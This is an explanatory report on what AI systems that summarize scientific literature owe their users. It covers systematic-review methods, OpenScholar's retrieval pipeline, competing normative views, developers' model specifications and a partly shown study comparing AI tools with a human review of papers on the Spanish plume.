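# What AI systems that summarize scientific literature owe their users

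## How scientific evidence is summarized, by people and by AI

In a literature review, an author gathers the papers on a question and explains what they show as a whole. Doctors and officials depend on reviews, as do scientists reading outside their own specialty, because far more research appears each year than anyone can read. Since 2024, several companies have offered AI systems that do some of this work. The user types a question and gets back a few paragraphs or a long report, with citations. In this report, an *AI literature reviewer* is any AI system that finds, summarizes or combines scientific papers for a user. Each is built around a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to produce text.

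People have only recently begun to ask what AI systems that summarize scientific literature owe their users. They have argued for decades about what a person who writes a review owes its readers, and in medicine they have turned their answers into detailed rules.

### Narrative and systematic reviews

The traditional form is the narrative review, in which an expert reads widely, picks the papers that seem to matter and describes the state of the field. The result can be excellent, but a reader cannot tell which papers the expert left out, or whether the expert's own opinions determined the selection.

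In a systematic review, researchers try to fix this by collecting all the studies that bear on one specific question, using a method they set beforehand. McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *Chapter 3* of the Cochrane Handbook, name criteria fixed in advance as one of the features that distinguish systematic reviews from narrative ones. Cochrane is a non-profit network, founded in 1993, that publishes systematic reviews on health, and its Handbook is a standard guide to the method. The World Health Organization has used dozens of Cochrane reviews as evidence for its guidelines.

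The work starts with a protocol. The team writes down the question, usually by naming a population, an intervention, a comparison and the outcomes of interest, and then states which studies will count and how it will analyse them. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) explain in *Chapter 1* of the Handbook that this is done because a review involves many judgements, which should depend as little as possible on what the studies found. They concede that some prior knowledge of the evidence is often inevitable.

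The team then searches several databases, trying not to limit the search by language or by whether a study was formally published, since a study's results can influence whether it is published. A broad search brings in many irrelevant papers, so the team screens them, first by title and abstract and then by full text. Cochrane requires at least two people, working independently, to decide whether each study is eligible. Flemyng and colleagues (2025), in a joint position statement by Cochrane and three other organizations, cite an estimate that when only one person screens the abstracts, the risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study is 13%.

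The team extracts data from the remaining studies, again in duplicate, and assesses each study's risk of bias, meaning whether the way researchers ran the study could have pushed the result in one direction. For example, the team checks how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. If the studies are similar enough, the team pools their results. Finally, it rates the certainty of the evidence as a whole, often on a scale from high to very low.

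Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chapter I* of the Handbook that a full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, but the people waiting for it often need an answer much sooner. Much of the appeal of AI literature reviewers is their speed.

### Pooling results: an example

The statistical pooling of results from two or more studies is called meta-analysis. Most versions of it are a weighted average. As Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Chapter 10*, of the Handbook, set it out, the analyst takes the effect $Y_i$ that each study estimated, gives it a weight $W_i$, and computes

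$$\text{pooled estimate} = \frac{\sum Y_i W_i}{\sum W_i}, \qquad W_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

where $SE_i$ is the standard error, a measure of how imprecise study $i$ is. Larger studies usually have smaller standard errors, so they count for more.

Cochrane's *Introduction to meta-analysis*, a set of training slides, has a made-up example of seven trials testing whether caffeinated coffee causes headaches. The slides give the counts and the weights. This report adds the risk ratio, which is the share of people with headaches in the caffeine group divided by the share in the decaf group. A value above 1 means headaches were more common with caffeine.

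| Trial | Headaches, caffeine | Headaches, decaf | Risk ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amore-Coffea | 2 of 31 | 10 of 34 | 0.22 | 6.6% |
| Deliciozza | 10 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 1.11 | 21.9% |
| Mama-Kaffa | 12 of 53 | 9 of 61 | 1.53 | 22.2% |
| Morrocona | 3 of 15 | 1 of 17 | 3.40 | 2.9% |
| Norscafe | 19 of 68 | 9 of 64 | 1.99 | 26.4% |
| Oohlahlazza | 4 of 35 | 2 of 37 | 2.11 | 5.1% |
| Piazza-Allerta | 8 of 35 | 6 of 37 | 1.41 | 14.9% |

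Applying the formula to the logarithms of the ratios, as is usual, gives a pooled risk ratio of about 1.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 2.00. The best single estimate is that headaches are about 38% more common with caffeine. The interval shows how far chance could have moved that estimate. Strictly, if researchers repeated the whole exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In practice, people treat the interval as the range of effects that fit the data, which here runs from a slight reduction in headaches to a doubling.

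Reporting only the 1.38 would leave readers thinking that caffeine causes headaches, and reporting only that the interval includes 1, the value for no effect, might leave them thinking that it doesn't. These trials establish neither, so a faithful summary needs both the 1.38 and the interval, though it is easy to omit one in a short sentence.

A confidence interval also covers less than many readers assume. It accounts for chance but not for bias. If all seven trials had the same flaw, pooling them would produce a narrower interval around a wrong number, which is why the team assesses risk of bias before pooling them. The simple formula also assumes that every trial estimates the same underlying effect. Analysts who doubt that can use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary from study to study.

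### One question on its way through OpenScholar

Companies seldom publish the full workings of their AI literature reviewers, but a team led from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released OpenScholar in 2024 along with its code and data. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage of the system, and *Nature* published the work in February 2026.

The general method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents relevant to the question and the LLM writes its answer from them. One of the team's examples is a physics question about ways to cool the motion of levitated nanoparticles.

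The system searches a store of 45 million open-access papers, built before anyone asks a question. The developers cut the text of each paper into blocks of 250 words, 234 million in all, and attached the paper's title to every block. A small model then converted each block into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The store lacks papers that exist only behind a paywall and anything newer than its last update, which was in October 2024 for the 2024 release. Cutting papers into blocks can also separate a finding from its limitations. For example, if physicists report a cooling method in one paragraph and mention a few paragraphs later that it works only in high vacuum, the two statements may land in different blocks, and the system can fetch the first without the second.

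The small model also converts the user's question into numbers, and the system picks the 100 blocks whose numbers are closest. An LLM then turns the question into keywords for Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, and the system adds the ten most cited papers for each keyword. It also adds ten results from a web search limited to academic sites. If a paper is not open access, the system gets only the abstract. It can easily miss a relevant paper because its authors used different vocabulary or because the paper is too recent to have many citations. The experts who tested OpenScholar noticed that it failed to find the most representative papers for some questions.

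By now there may be a thousand candidate blocks, which a second model, the reranker, sorts. It is slower than the first model but more accurate, because it processes the question and a block together instead of comparing two lists of numbers. The system keeps at most three blocks from any one paper and also uses citation counts in the ranking. In the tests on questions that needed several papers, the LLM wrote its first draft from the ten best blocks, roughly 2,500 words of source text. When Asai and colleagues removed the reranker from the version that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, its score for citation accuracy on computer science questions fell from 39.5 to 22.9 out of 100.

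The LLM then writes a draft, with numbered markers that tie statements to blocks. For the physics question, the published extract names feedback cooling and cooling inside an optical cavity, and cites a different paper for each. Even with the right blocks, the LLM can make several kinds of mistake at this step. It can misread a passage, for example by presenting a method that the authors rejected as one they recommended. It can put a marker on the wrong sentence, so that the paper on cavities appears to support the claim about feedback. It can also drop a qualification. According to its title, the paper cited for feedback cooling is about a microsphere, while the user had asked about nanoparticles, which are far smaller. The method may well work for both, but a physicist would want to know that the evidence came from the larger object.

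After writing a draft, the LLM produces up to three sentences of feedback on it, such as a remark that the answer covers only one type of experiment. If something is missing, the LLM also writes a new search query, the retrieval runs again, and the LLM revises the draft using the new blocks. This is the only step where a paper missed in the first search has a good chance of being included. Revision doesn't always improve the answer. While preparing training data, the team had an LLM compare first drafts with final ones, and it judged the first draft better about 20% of the time, because the final one was over-edited or repetitive.

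Finally, the LLM checks the citations. If a claim needs support but has none, the LLM searches the retrieved blocks and inserts a citation. On balance the check helps (without it, the same citation score fell from 39.5 to 30.6), but it means the LLM can write a sentence first and then judge whether a passage supports it, whereas a careful human author starts with the source.

This sequence includes no risk-of-bias assessment, pooling or rating of certainty. OpenScholar ranks a block of text by its relevance to the question and, to some degree, by how often other papers cite the trial it comes from, whether that trial is small and flawed or large and sound. OpenScholar is therefore closer to a very fast narrative review than to a systematic one. According to *Computer science* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the publication, its developers stress that systems of this kind cannot fully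 automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

### Deep research agents, and models that answer from memory

OpenScholar takes each question through the same stages in an order set by its developers, apart from the revision step. This makes the system predictable and cheap to run, but early mistakes are hard to undo. According to *SurveyWeave* (2026), older programs that write survey articles have the same problem. They retrieve papers, draw up an outline and then write, running each stage only once, so errors in retrieval or organization carry through to the final text.

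In a deep research agent, the LLM directs the search. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the design to three actions: searching the web, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets; fetching a page, which returns its full content; and stopping to write. After each search or fetch, the LLM chooses the next action based on what it has collected so far. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that otherwise quite different products are converging on this loop.

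Given the physics question, an agent might start with a general search, learn from the first paper that feedback cooling comes in several variants, and then search for each variant by name. It can open a whole paper instead of a 250-word block, so it is more likely to catch the remark about high vacuum. But a misreading in the second step can send the next twenty searches in the wrong direction. The LLM also decides when to stop, based on whether the material seems sufficient, whereas in a systematic review the reviewers set the scope of the search before seeing any results. According to *SurveyWeave*, the commercial agents are built for reports that rest on dozens of web pages, while a systematic review aims to cover every eligible study.

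An LLM can also answer without searching, using only what it learned in training. It then generates a reference as it generates any other text, by producing words that are likely to come next, so the author, title and year can look plausible without belonging to a real paper. When Asai and colleagues asked LLMs from 2024 for references this way, between 78% and 98% of the papers the models cited did not exist. Those models are now old, but this way of answering still differs from the other two, because a system that retrieves documents can at least link each citation to a text that somebody can open.

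The three can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since they all produce fluent prose with references. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer an agent called Deep Research. Elicit combines retrieval from many sources with report writing. Consensus is a search platform for academic papers, and Google Scholar Labs is a tool for discovering them. *Lignin-Based Adhesives for Various Packaging Applications*, a 2026 review article in materials science, reports using both to find and screen papers. The publisher Elsevier sells Scopus AI, which writes summaries from the Scopus database. *Reflections on the Potential and Risks of AI for Scientific Article Writing* quotes Elsevier as saying that the database covers more than 27,000 journals. Price (2026), in *Journal Article*, notes that parts of OpenScholar are open to anyone through Asta, a set of research tools. It is much less clear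 how most of the commercial products choose and rank their sources than how OpenScholar does. Flemyng and colleagues complain that commercially driven AI tools are often opaque about their limitations, and ask developers to publish evaluations that people writing reviews can inspect.

### Who reads the answers, and what they can check

Researchers who ask about their own field are best able to check the answer. They can usually open the cited papers through a university subscription and judge whether the methods support the claim, and they will probably notice if a landmark study is missing. They lose much of this advantage in a neighboring field, where they can still open the papers but no longer know which ones should be cited.

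A doctor can see that the patients in a trial were twenty years younger than the patient being treated, and that the result may not apply, but rarely has an afternoon to read fifteen papers. Policy analysts also tend to be short of time, and many work across subjects in which they have no training. They can check that a figure appears in its source, but they mostly have to rely on others to judge whether the study behind it was sound.

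A member of the public can follow a link, see that the paper exists and often read its abstract, but a paywall or technical vocabulary may keep them from reading or understanding the rest. For health questions, Cochrane's reviews are sometimes a good alternative. They come with plain-language summaries and, as Cumpston and colleagues explain, are free to read in many countries. Someone with a question about a common treatment can compare the AI's answer with one of these reviews. There may be nothing comparable for a question in materials science.

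None of these users can easily check whether the answer is complete. Systematic reviewers report which sources they searched and which criteria they applied, because clear reporting lets other people repeat the methods and try to verify the results (Cochrane, 2026). The citations in an AI-written answer show which papers went into it, but not those left out, such as a paper that the retriever ranked 101st. Users would have to run their own search to find that paper.

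## Three views of what an AI literature reviewer owes its users

Users can check so little of an AI-written answer themselves that it matters what its developers commit to doing for them. On the systematic-review view, a system that tells people what the research shows has to meet the standards that Cochrane and similar bodies set for human reviewers. On the practical view, it owes people a prompt answer that they can check, and the fair test is whether they end up better informed than they would be without it. On the pluralist view, it owes them an account of the literature that shows scientists' disagreements and the variety of their approaches. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both published long statements of how their models should behave, draw on more than one.

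### The standard of a systematic review

Much of the case for strictness comes from how people use reviews. Thousands of doctors may follow a health ministry's treatment guideline, so a mistake in the underlying review can reach far more patients than a mistake by any one doctor. Flemyng and colleagues wrote their 2025 position statement on AI for four organizations that publish such reviews: Cochrane; the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy; JBI, a health-care research institute; and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. They call evidence synthesis, their term for systematic reviews and similar work, the "cornerstone of trusted, evidence-informed decision making".

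Readers can't tell a sound review from a biased one just by reading it, since both cite real papers and both may be well written. Advocates of systematic reviews conclude that trust has to come from the method, and they can cite evidence from medicine before the method became common. In *A Comparison of Results of Meta-analyses of Randomized Control Trials and Recommendations of Clinical Experts*, Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992) compared the pooled results of heart attack treatment trials available at each date with the advice experts were giving in reviews and textbook chapters. The experts often left out important advances or recommended them late. Several kept recommending treatments that had no effect on deaths or were potentially harmful. The experts knew the field well but had no procedure that made them find and count every trial. An LLM that writes from the ten passages its search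 ranked highest also lacks such a procedure.

The method also has to be open to inspection, because otherwise nobody can find its mistakes. Flemyng and colleagues describe AI as prone to opaque decision-making, built-in bias and fabricated output. Suppose two officials put the same question to the same AI system a month apart and get different papers and a different conclusion. With two systematic reviews, they could compare the search strategies and lists of excluded studies to find where the reviews diverged. They could do none of this with most commercial AI systems, so they would have no grounds for preferring either answer. If the company had replaced the model in the meantime, they couldn't even rerun the first search.

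All four organizations let authors use AI if the authors can show that it doesn't compromise the rigor of the review. In Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng describes the aim as "ensuring that AI enhances, rather than undermines, the evidence we produce". But their position covers only authors who publish with them. Applying the same standard to a chatbot that answers a nurse's question requires the further premise that the duty comes from reliance. If the nurse takes the answer for a summary of the evidence and acts on it, the patient runs the same risk as if it had come from a journal.

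The nurse, though, can't wait two years. For many questions no systematic review exists, and if a standard rules out every faster answer, the nurse has to rely on their own memory or a colleague's. Flemyng and colleagues partly agree. They treat the use of AI as one more trade-off against urgency and resources, and they ask authors to consider who will use the synthesis and how much error is acceptable for its purpose. They note that teams doing rapid reviews often have one person screen the abstracts, and they suggest that AI, as a second screener, could reduce the risk of missing studies. So even the people who set the standard allow shortcuts, provided someone justifies and reports them. A fast AI system could at least report its shortcuts in a line or two, for example by stating that it searched only open-access papers, ran one search and did not assess the quality of the studies.

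Users also may not need to inspect the method. Doctors rely on blood tests whose chemistry they couldn't explain, because laboratories have tried the tests on samples with known values. Researchers could test an AI literature reviewer in the same way, on questions that careful human reviews have already answered. Flemyng and colleagues presumably see some value in such tests, since they want developers to publish evaluations. But they add that authors can place more confidence in an evaluation when its topics resemble their own. The comparison with blood tests is weaker here, because a laboratory sees the same kind of sample every day, while users can ask an AI literature reviewer about anything. A good record on drug trials is weak evidence of how it will do on adhesives.

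Some questions hardly suit systematic review. A physicist who asks how to cool a levitated nanoparticle has no patients to define, no comparison group and probably nothing to pool. All that remains of the systematic-review view is the requirement that the system report where it looked and how it chose its papers. Supporters of the other two views would mostly accept that requirement.

### Prompt answers that users can check

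People who build AI research assistants start from the problem that readers have too much to read. Messeri and Crockett (2024) criticize this project in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, but they describe its appeal fairly. Scientists face an exponentially growing literature of uneven quality, and they hope for a tireless system that can search and summarize it more completely and with less bias than people do.

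Systematic reviews are a poor remedy for the flood of new research because they are slow, expensive and soon out of date. *The Significant Cost of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* (Michelson and Reuter, 2019) estimates the average cost of one review at about $141,000. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews and found that half had new evidence important enough to call for an update within five and a half years, and 23% within two years. For 7%, that evidence already existed when the review was published.

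OpenScholar answers a question for 1 to 5 cents. By February 2026, more than 30,000 people had asked its demonstration version nearly 90,000 questions, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026). Its builders had experts compare its answers with ones written by doctoral students and postdocs. The experts preferred the system's answer 51% of the time when it ran on a small open model and 70% when it ran on GPT-4o. The builders conclude that OpenScholar can support and speed up research, a more modest claim than the headline's.

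People make mistakes too. A person screening papers alone misses studies, and the heart specialists whom Antman and colleagues examined published outdated advice. The specialists' errors support the systematic-review view, since a better method would have caught them, but they also show the quality of advice readers were getting when no systematic review was available.

A policy analyst preparing for a Friday meeting about whether schools should start later in the morning might spend half an hour with a search engine and find perhaps three abstracts and a review from 2016. An AI literature reviewer will produce an answer with, say, fifteen cited claims. If comparing a claim with the linked passage takes three minutes, the analyst can check the whole answer in forty-five minutes, or the four most important claims in twelve, and will probably be better prepared than after reading three abstracts.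 A developer who withheld the answer because it fell short of Cochrane's standard would not help the analyst. The developer owes the analyst a system that ties each claim to a passage the analyst can open. The system should also report what it failed to find, because the analyst can't discover that by checking the links.

The argument depends on what users would otherwise have done, and that changes once the tool exists. When a quick answer is available, fewer people may open the Cochrane review, even where a good, recent one exists. Funders may begin to question paying $141,000 for the next one. If so, after some years the alternative to the AI-written answer will be worse, partly because of AI, and the AI-written answer will look better by comparison without having improved. It might even have got worse, since an AI literature reviewer relies on human reviews as sources.

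Forty-five minutes is also a long time for someone who used AI because they were short of time, and making an answer checkable protects only the users who check it.

The experts' preferences are weaker support than they first appear. OpenScholar's answers averaged 706 or 1,447 words, depending on the version, compared with 424 for the human-written ones. Its builders attribute the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth, but part of it may be for length itself, and an expert can like an answer without having opened every source. A reader who commented on the article in Times Higher Education worried instead that such a service "simulates the results of learning but bypasses the learning process". The analyst loses little by skipping that process, but learning the field may be a doctoral student's main reason to write a literature review.

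Comparing AI with the alternatives seems right for an individual user with a deadline, but it is a poor guide for a ministry or university deciding what its staff should rely on for the next ten years, because that decision will change the alternatives.

### Keeping disagreement and variety visible

Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, wrote the best-known statement of the pluralist view. They read recent publications in which scientists proposed uses for AI, and sorted the proposals into four roles. They call the literature reviewer's role the Oracle. In the other three, AI generates artificial data, analyses large datasets or judges papers submitted for publication. Messeri and Crockett ask what happens when scientists come to trust a tool that works, and spend little time on fabricated references and similar errors, which other researchers had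 already discussed at length.

Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can know everything, so people rely on others who know more and easily mistake those people's understanding for their own. In one experiment that they cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it higher, though they had no basis for doing so. In other studies, people who looked up explanations online and students who answered test questions with help from AI overestimated their own knowledge. Messeri and Crockett expect AI summaries to have the same effect, especially because people are drawn to simple, broad explanations, which a summary of a whole literature provides. A physicist who reads one clear page on feedback cooling may feel ready to choose a method without having seen how many experiments failed or why two laboratories still disagree.

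Messeri and Crockett also see a danger to science as a whole, which they compare to monoculture in farming. Planting a single crop is more efficient, but one pest can then destroy the entire harvest. In science, cheap, quick methods tend to spread, and the questions that suit them crowd out the rest. When online studies became popular in the social sciences, for example, researchers relied more on asking people about their behavior and less on observing it, because questionnaires are easy to put online. Messeri and Crockett expect AI to have a similar effect, and they think scientists may not notice because so many new results will be coming in.

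Something similar could happen with reading. Ten scientists who search on their own will find partly different sets of papers, and one of them may mention an odd result that the others missed. If all ten ask the same system, and it favors highly cited papers, they may all miss the result.

Messeri and Crockett also doubt that an AI summary can be neutral. Scientists' backgrounds influence which questions they ask and which answers satisfy them. When nearly all scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their shared outlook for neutrality, and this became apparent only as the profession grew more diverse. Some advocates of AI hope that it will be less prone than people to cherry-pick the literature. Messeri and Crockett argue that AI tools also reflect an outlook, which comes from their training data and developers, and that the tools' apparent objectivity makes this outlook harder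 to notice. In the Yale University press release *Doing more but learning less* (2024), Crockett said that replacing diverse standpoints with AI tools would set back efforts to bring more perspectives into science.

A more accurate model would not remove these risks, and it could increase them by giving people more reason to trust it uncritically. Messeri and Crockett don't oppose all use of AI in research, and they consider the risk to individuals lower when scientists use it for tasks they could do themselves. But the risk of monoculture remains even then, because competent people also adopt whatever makes them more productive.

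Most of the experiments they cite on illusions of understanding are about internet searches or human experts, so applying them to AI-written reviews takes some extrapolation. The monoculture was also a forecast in 2024. Human authors can produce something like it, since one admired review article can determine what a whole field reads for a decade. With an LLM, a user can at least ask for the best paper on the other side, which costs a few cents, though it is unclear whether many users do.

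Presenting a variety of views can also mislead readers about the state of the evidence, as when a summary gives equal space to forty sound trials and two weak ones that point the other way. Messeri and Crockett wrote about scientists, whereas a parent who wants to know whether a child's fever needs a doctor doesn't contribute to the variety of science and has little use for a survey of competing schools of thought.

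### Inductive risk

Another argument for the pluralist view comes from the philosophy of science. It concerns when a reviewer decides to write "caffeine causes headaches" and add nothing more.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be, he argued, depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

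A simple formula captures the point. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true, $F$ the harm from acting on it if it is false, and $M$ the harm from failing to act on it if it is true. Acting does less expected harm than not acting when $(1-p)F < pM$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If acting on a false claim is 99 times as bad as ignoring a true one, the threshold is 0.99. A reviewer can learn something about $p$ from trials of the claim, but $F$ and $M$ depend on who will act and what they care about.

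The conclusion drawn from the coffee trials in the worked example depends on the choice of threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled risk ratio just included 1, the value for no effect. A 90% interval computed from the same data runs from about 1.02 to 1.89 and excludes 1, so an author who had settled on 90% could have called the effect statistically significant. The usual 95% is a convention that keeps false alarms fairly rare, but it also causes researchers to miss more of the effects that exist.

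Someone with frequent headaches loses little by giving up coffee and might reasonably act on these trials. A regulator considering a warning label would want more evidence. If an AI literature reviewer gives both of them the same one-sentence verdict, it has in effect decided for both how much evidence is enough.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to the steps before the conclusion. One example is research on whether dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumors, because some slides were hard to classify. Counting the doubtful cases as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while leaving them out may expose the public to harm. An AI literature reviewer faces doubtful cases throughout its work, when it decides whether a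 paper is relevant or whether a passage supports a claim. Whoever sets the cutoffs for these decisions determines which errors will be more common.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. Rudner had foreseen this answer and argued that a scientist who states that the probability is 0.8 has accepted a claim about the evidence, which could also be wrong. Betz (2013), in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, suggested that scientists can avoid this difficulty by hedging a statement until hardly anyone could reasonably doubt it. For instance, they can fairly safely report the whole range of effects that fit the coffee trials.

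For a question like the one about coffee, Jeffrey and Betz seem to have the stronger argument, because an AI literature reviewer can easily print the interval and let users apply their own thresholds. Their advice helps much less with selecting papers. The system can't usefully attach a probability to each of the hundreds of passages it left out, and a user with time to read them all would hardly need the system. Douglas's version of the argument therefore still applies to selection, and it gives users a reason to ask developers to disclose the cutoffs or let users change them.

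### What developers ask of their own models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The current version, released on October 29, 2026, was reorganized around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), two of which bear directly on literature reviews. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about, and facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An earlier update, dated August 18 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for literature reviews because a user who asks *why* caffeine causes headaches has already assumed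 that it does.

Much of this fits the practical view. OpenAI describes faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation of its approach, and the user with a Friday deadline intends to get an answer. The passages on users' own judgment are closer to the pluralist view. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several of them in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). In one, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. Rudner's argument leads to much the same advice for a system that summarizes trials, since the user knows best which mistake would be worse.

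In February 2025, OpenAI introduced a principle for disputed questions called "Seek the truth together". Under it, models should help users make their own decisions, default to objectivity and avoid steering people toward an agenda. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promised never to use its own behind-the-scenes instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. An example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a version since superseded, suggests how this could work in practice. A user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved answer explains the typical cause, mentions others and advises when to see a doctor, while the answer that breaks the rules names only one diagnosis.

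These rules have limits. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the February 2025 version ranked the rule on expressing uncertainty as a guideline, a weaker status than it gave the rules on objectivity. Context can override a guideline without a request from the user. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new version, reports that OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that models can follow users' preferences more closely. Some users will prefer short, confident answers. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases, which make up much of disputed science. KIberblick also notes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

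Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company puts more weight on character and judgment than OpenAI does, and Mowshowitz thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened. Anthropic wants Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has, and to follow the evidence even where it conflicts with an official scientific body's position. Some supporters of the systematic-review view would find that alarming, since an official position may rest on a far more careful review than any Claude has done in the conversation. On contested questions, Claude should offer balanced information and be slow to promote its own opinions, but where the evidence is clear it should say so plainly. Anthropic's reason for protecting users' independent thinking resembles Messeri and Crockett's concern about monoculture. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all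 toward its own views could influence society far more than any single person doing the same.

Neither company requires a protocol, a complete search or an assessment of each study's quality before a model summarizes research. Both wrote general rules for conversation, so a model could follow them while summarizing, with appropriate confidence, only the ten papers it happened to find.

### Where the views part

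Better measurements would settle some of this disagreement. If AI literature reviewers find the same studies as a Cochrane team and reach the same conclusions, it is hard to justify telling a doctor to wait two years for the human review. The practical view fails by its own standard if they do worse than a hurried person with a search engine.

The practical view also depends heavily on whether citations support the claims attached to them. The analyst with forty-five minutes can cope with one bad citation in fifteen. If five were bad, the analyst would have to redo the search, and the AI's answer would have saved no time.

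Jeffrey's advice to report the probability only works if the probability reaches the user. An LLM that shortens a paper may drop the interval, or the remark that all the patients were over seventy, and the user will then receive a verdict even if nobody meant to give one. This would be a failure on all three views, which differ only on how much of it users should tolerate in exchange for speed.

When studies disagree, measurement alone can't determine what to write. A systematic reviewer would look for differences in method that explain the conflict, and would pool the results if that made sense. A developer mindful of the analyst's deadline would want the best current estimate, with a warning. Messeri and Crockett would presumably want users to see what the opposing camps believe and why. If forty sound trials opposed two weak ones, all of them could accept nearly the same paragraph. They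 would differ mainly when the evidence was close.

Individual users have little reason to ask whether AI narrows science, since the analyst gains nothing when strangers read different papers. If AI literature reviewers do narrow what scientists read, customers are unlikely to complain, and a test of whether each user is better off will not detect the loss.

The views also differ on who should catch mistakes. Flemyng and colleagues hold a review's authors responsible for all of it, including any part that AI did. Under the practical view, users check the answer by opening the links. Under the pluralist view, other scientists who have read different papers will object to mistakes. An AI-written answer to a private question has no human author, and other scientists never see it, so only the user is left to catch its mistakes.

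## How AI reviews compare with reviews done by people

Most researchers who compare AI with human reviewers test one step of the job, such as screening abstracts. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process, from the first search to the finished synthesis, on a subject where they already knew every paper.

### Searching for 102 known papers

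The subject was the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had led a human review of it, published in 2025, which covered 102 articles containing the exact phrase "Spanish plume". He and his co-authors had read them all and found that 18 discussed the plume in substance and 84 only mentioned it in passing.

Al Kalbani and colleagues used the same prompt to ask five AI tools for as many peer-reviewed articles containing the phrase as they could find. Three were the deep research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The other two, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can operate its browser. An article counted as found only if the tool named it. The two coding agents then searched again after a researcher signed in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions.

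| Tool | Found without a library login, or with login not controlled | Found after login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude, web interface | 7 | not tested |

The best of the first searches found 41% of the relevant articles. Together, the five tools found 57 of the 102, though a few of the other 45 may be among 19 that Gemini counted but didn't name.

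These figures slightly understate how well the tools did, since someone who wants to understand the plume wouldn't need most of the 84 passing mentions. But the tools also found only 4 to 12 of the 18 most important articles.

Access explains much of this. Web of Science, a subscription database, indexes only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase. Google Scholar, which covers full text, returned 183 but interrupted both agents with a test meant to keep out automated users. Many older articles in the journal *Weather* exist online only as scanned images, so no search can match a phrase inside them. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles. Codex could access the site and found eight. Signing in to the library also got the agents past some of these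 blocks, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the subscriptions themselves.

The five tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A user without a university login will tend to get recent, open-access articles, and can't tell from a fluent answer that older or paywalled work is missing.

### Reading the papers and writing the synthesis

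For the next stage, Al Kalbani and colleagues removed the access problem by giving PDFs of all 102 papers to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. Each tool had to fill in a database with one row per article, with details including how the article used the term, a supporting quotation and its page number.

All three tools recognized the 18 substantial articles, but they also classed many passing mentions as substantial: 40% for Claude Code, 77% for NotebookLM and 79% for Codex. Codex labelled 84 articles as substantial when only 18 were, a precision of 21%. A review built on Codex's database would make the subject look much more thoroughly studied than it is.

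The tools were better at copying than at judging. A script compared every quotation in the databases with the PDFs. All 100 of Codex's quotations appeared word for word on the page it cited. Claude Code's 101 quotations were all genuine, but three had the wrong page number. NotebookLM altered the wording of seven of its 101 quotations and gave the wrong page for more than half of the rest.

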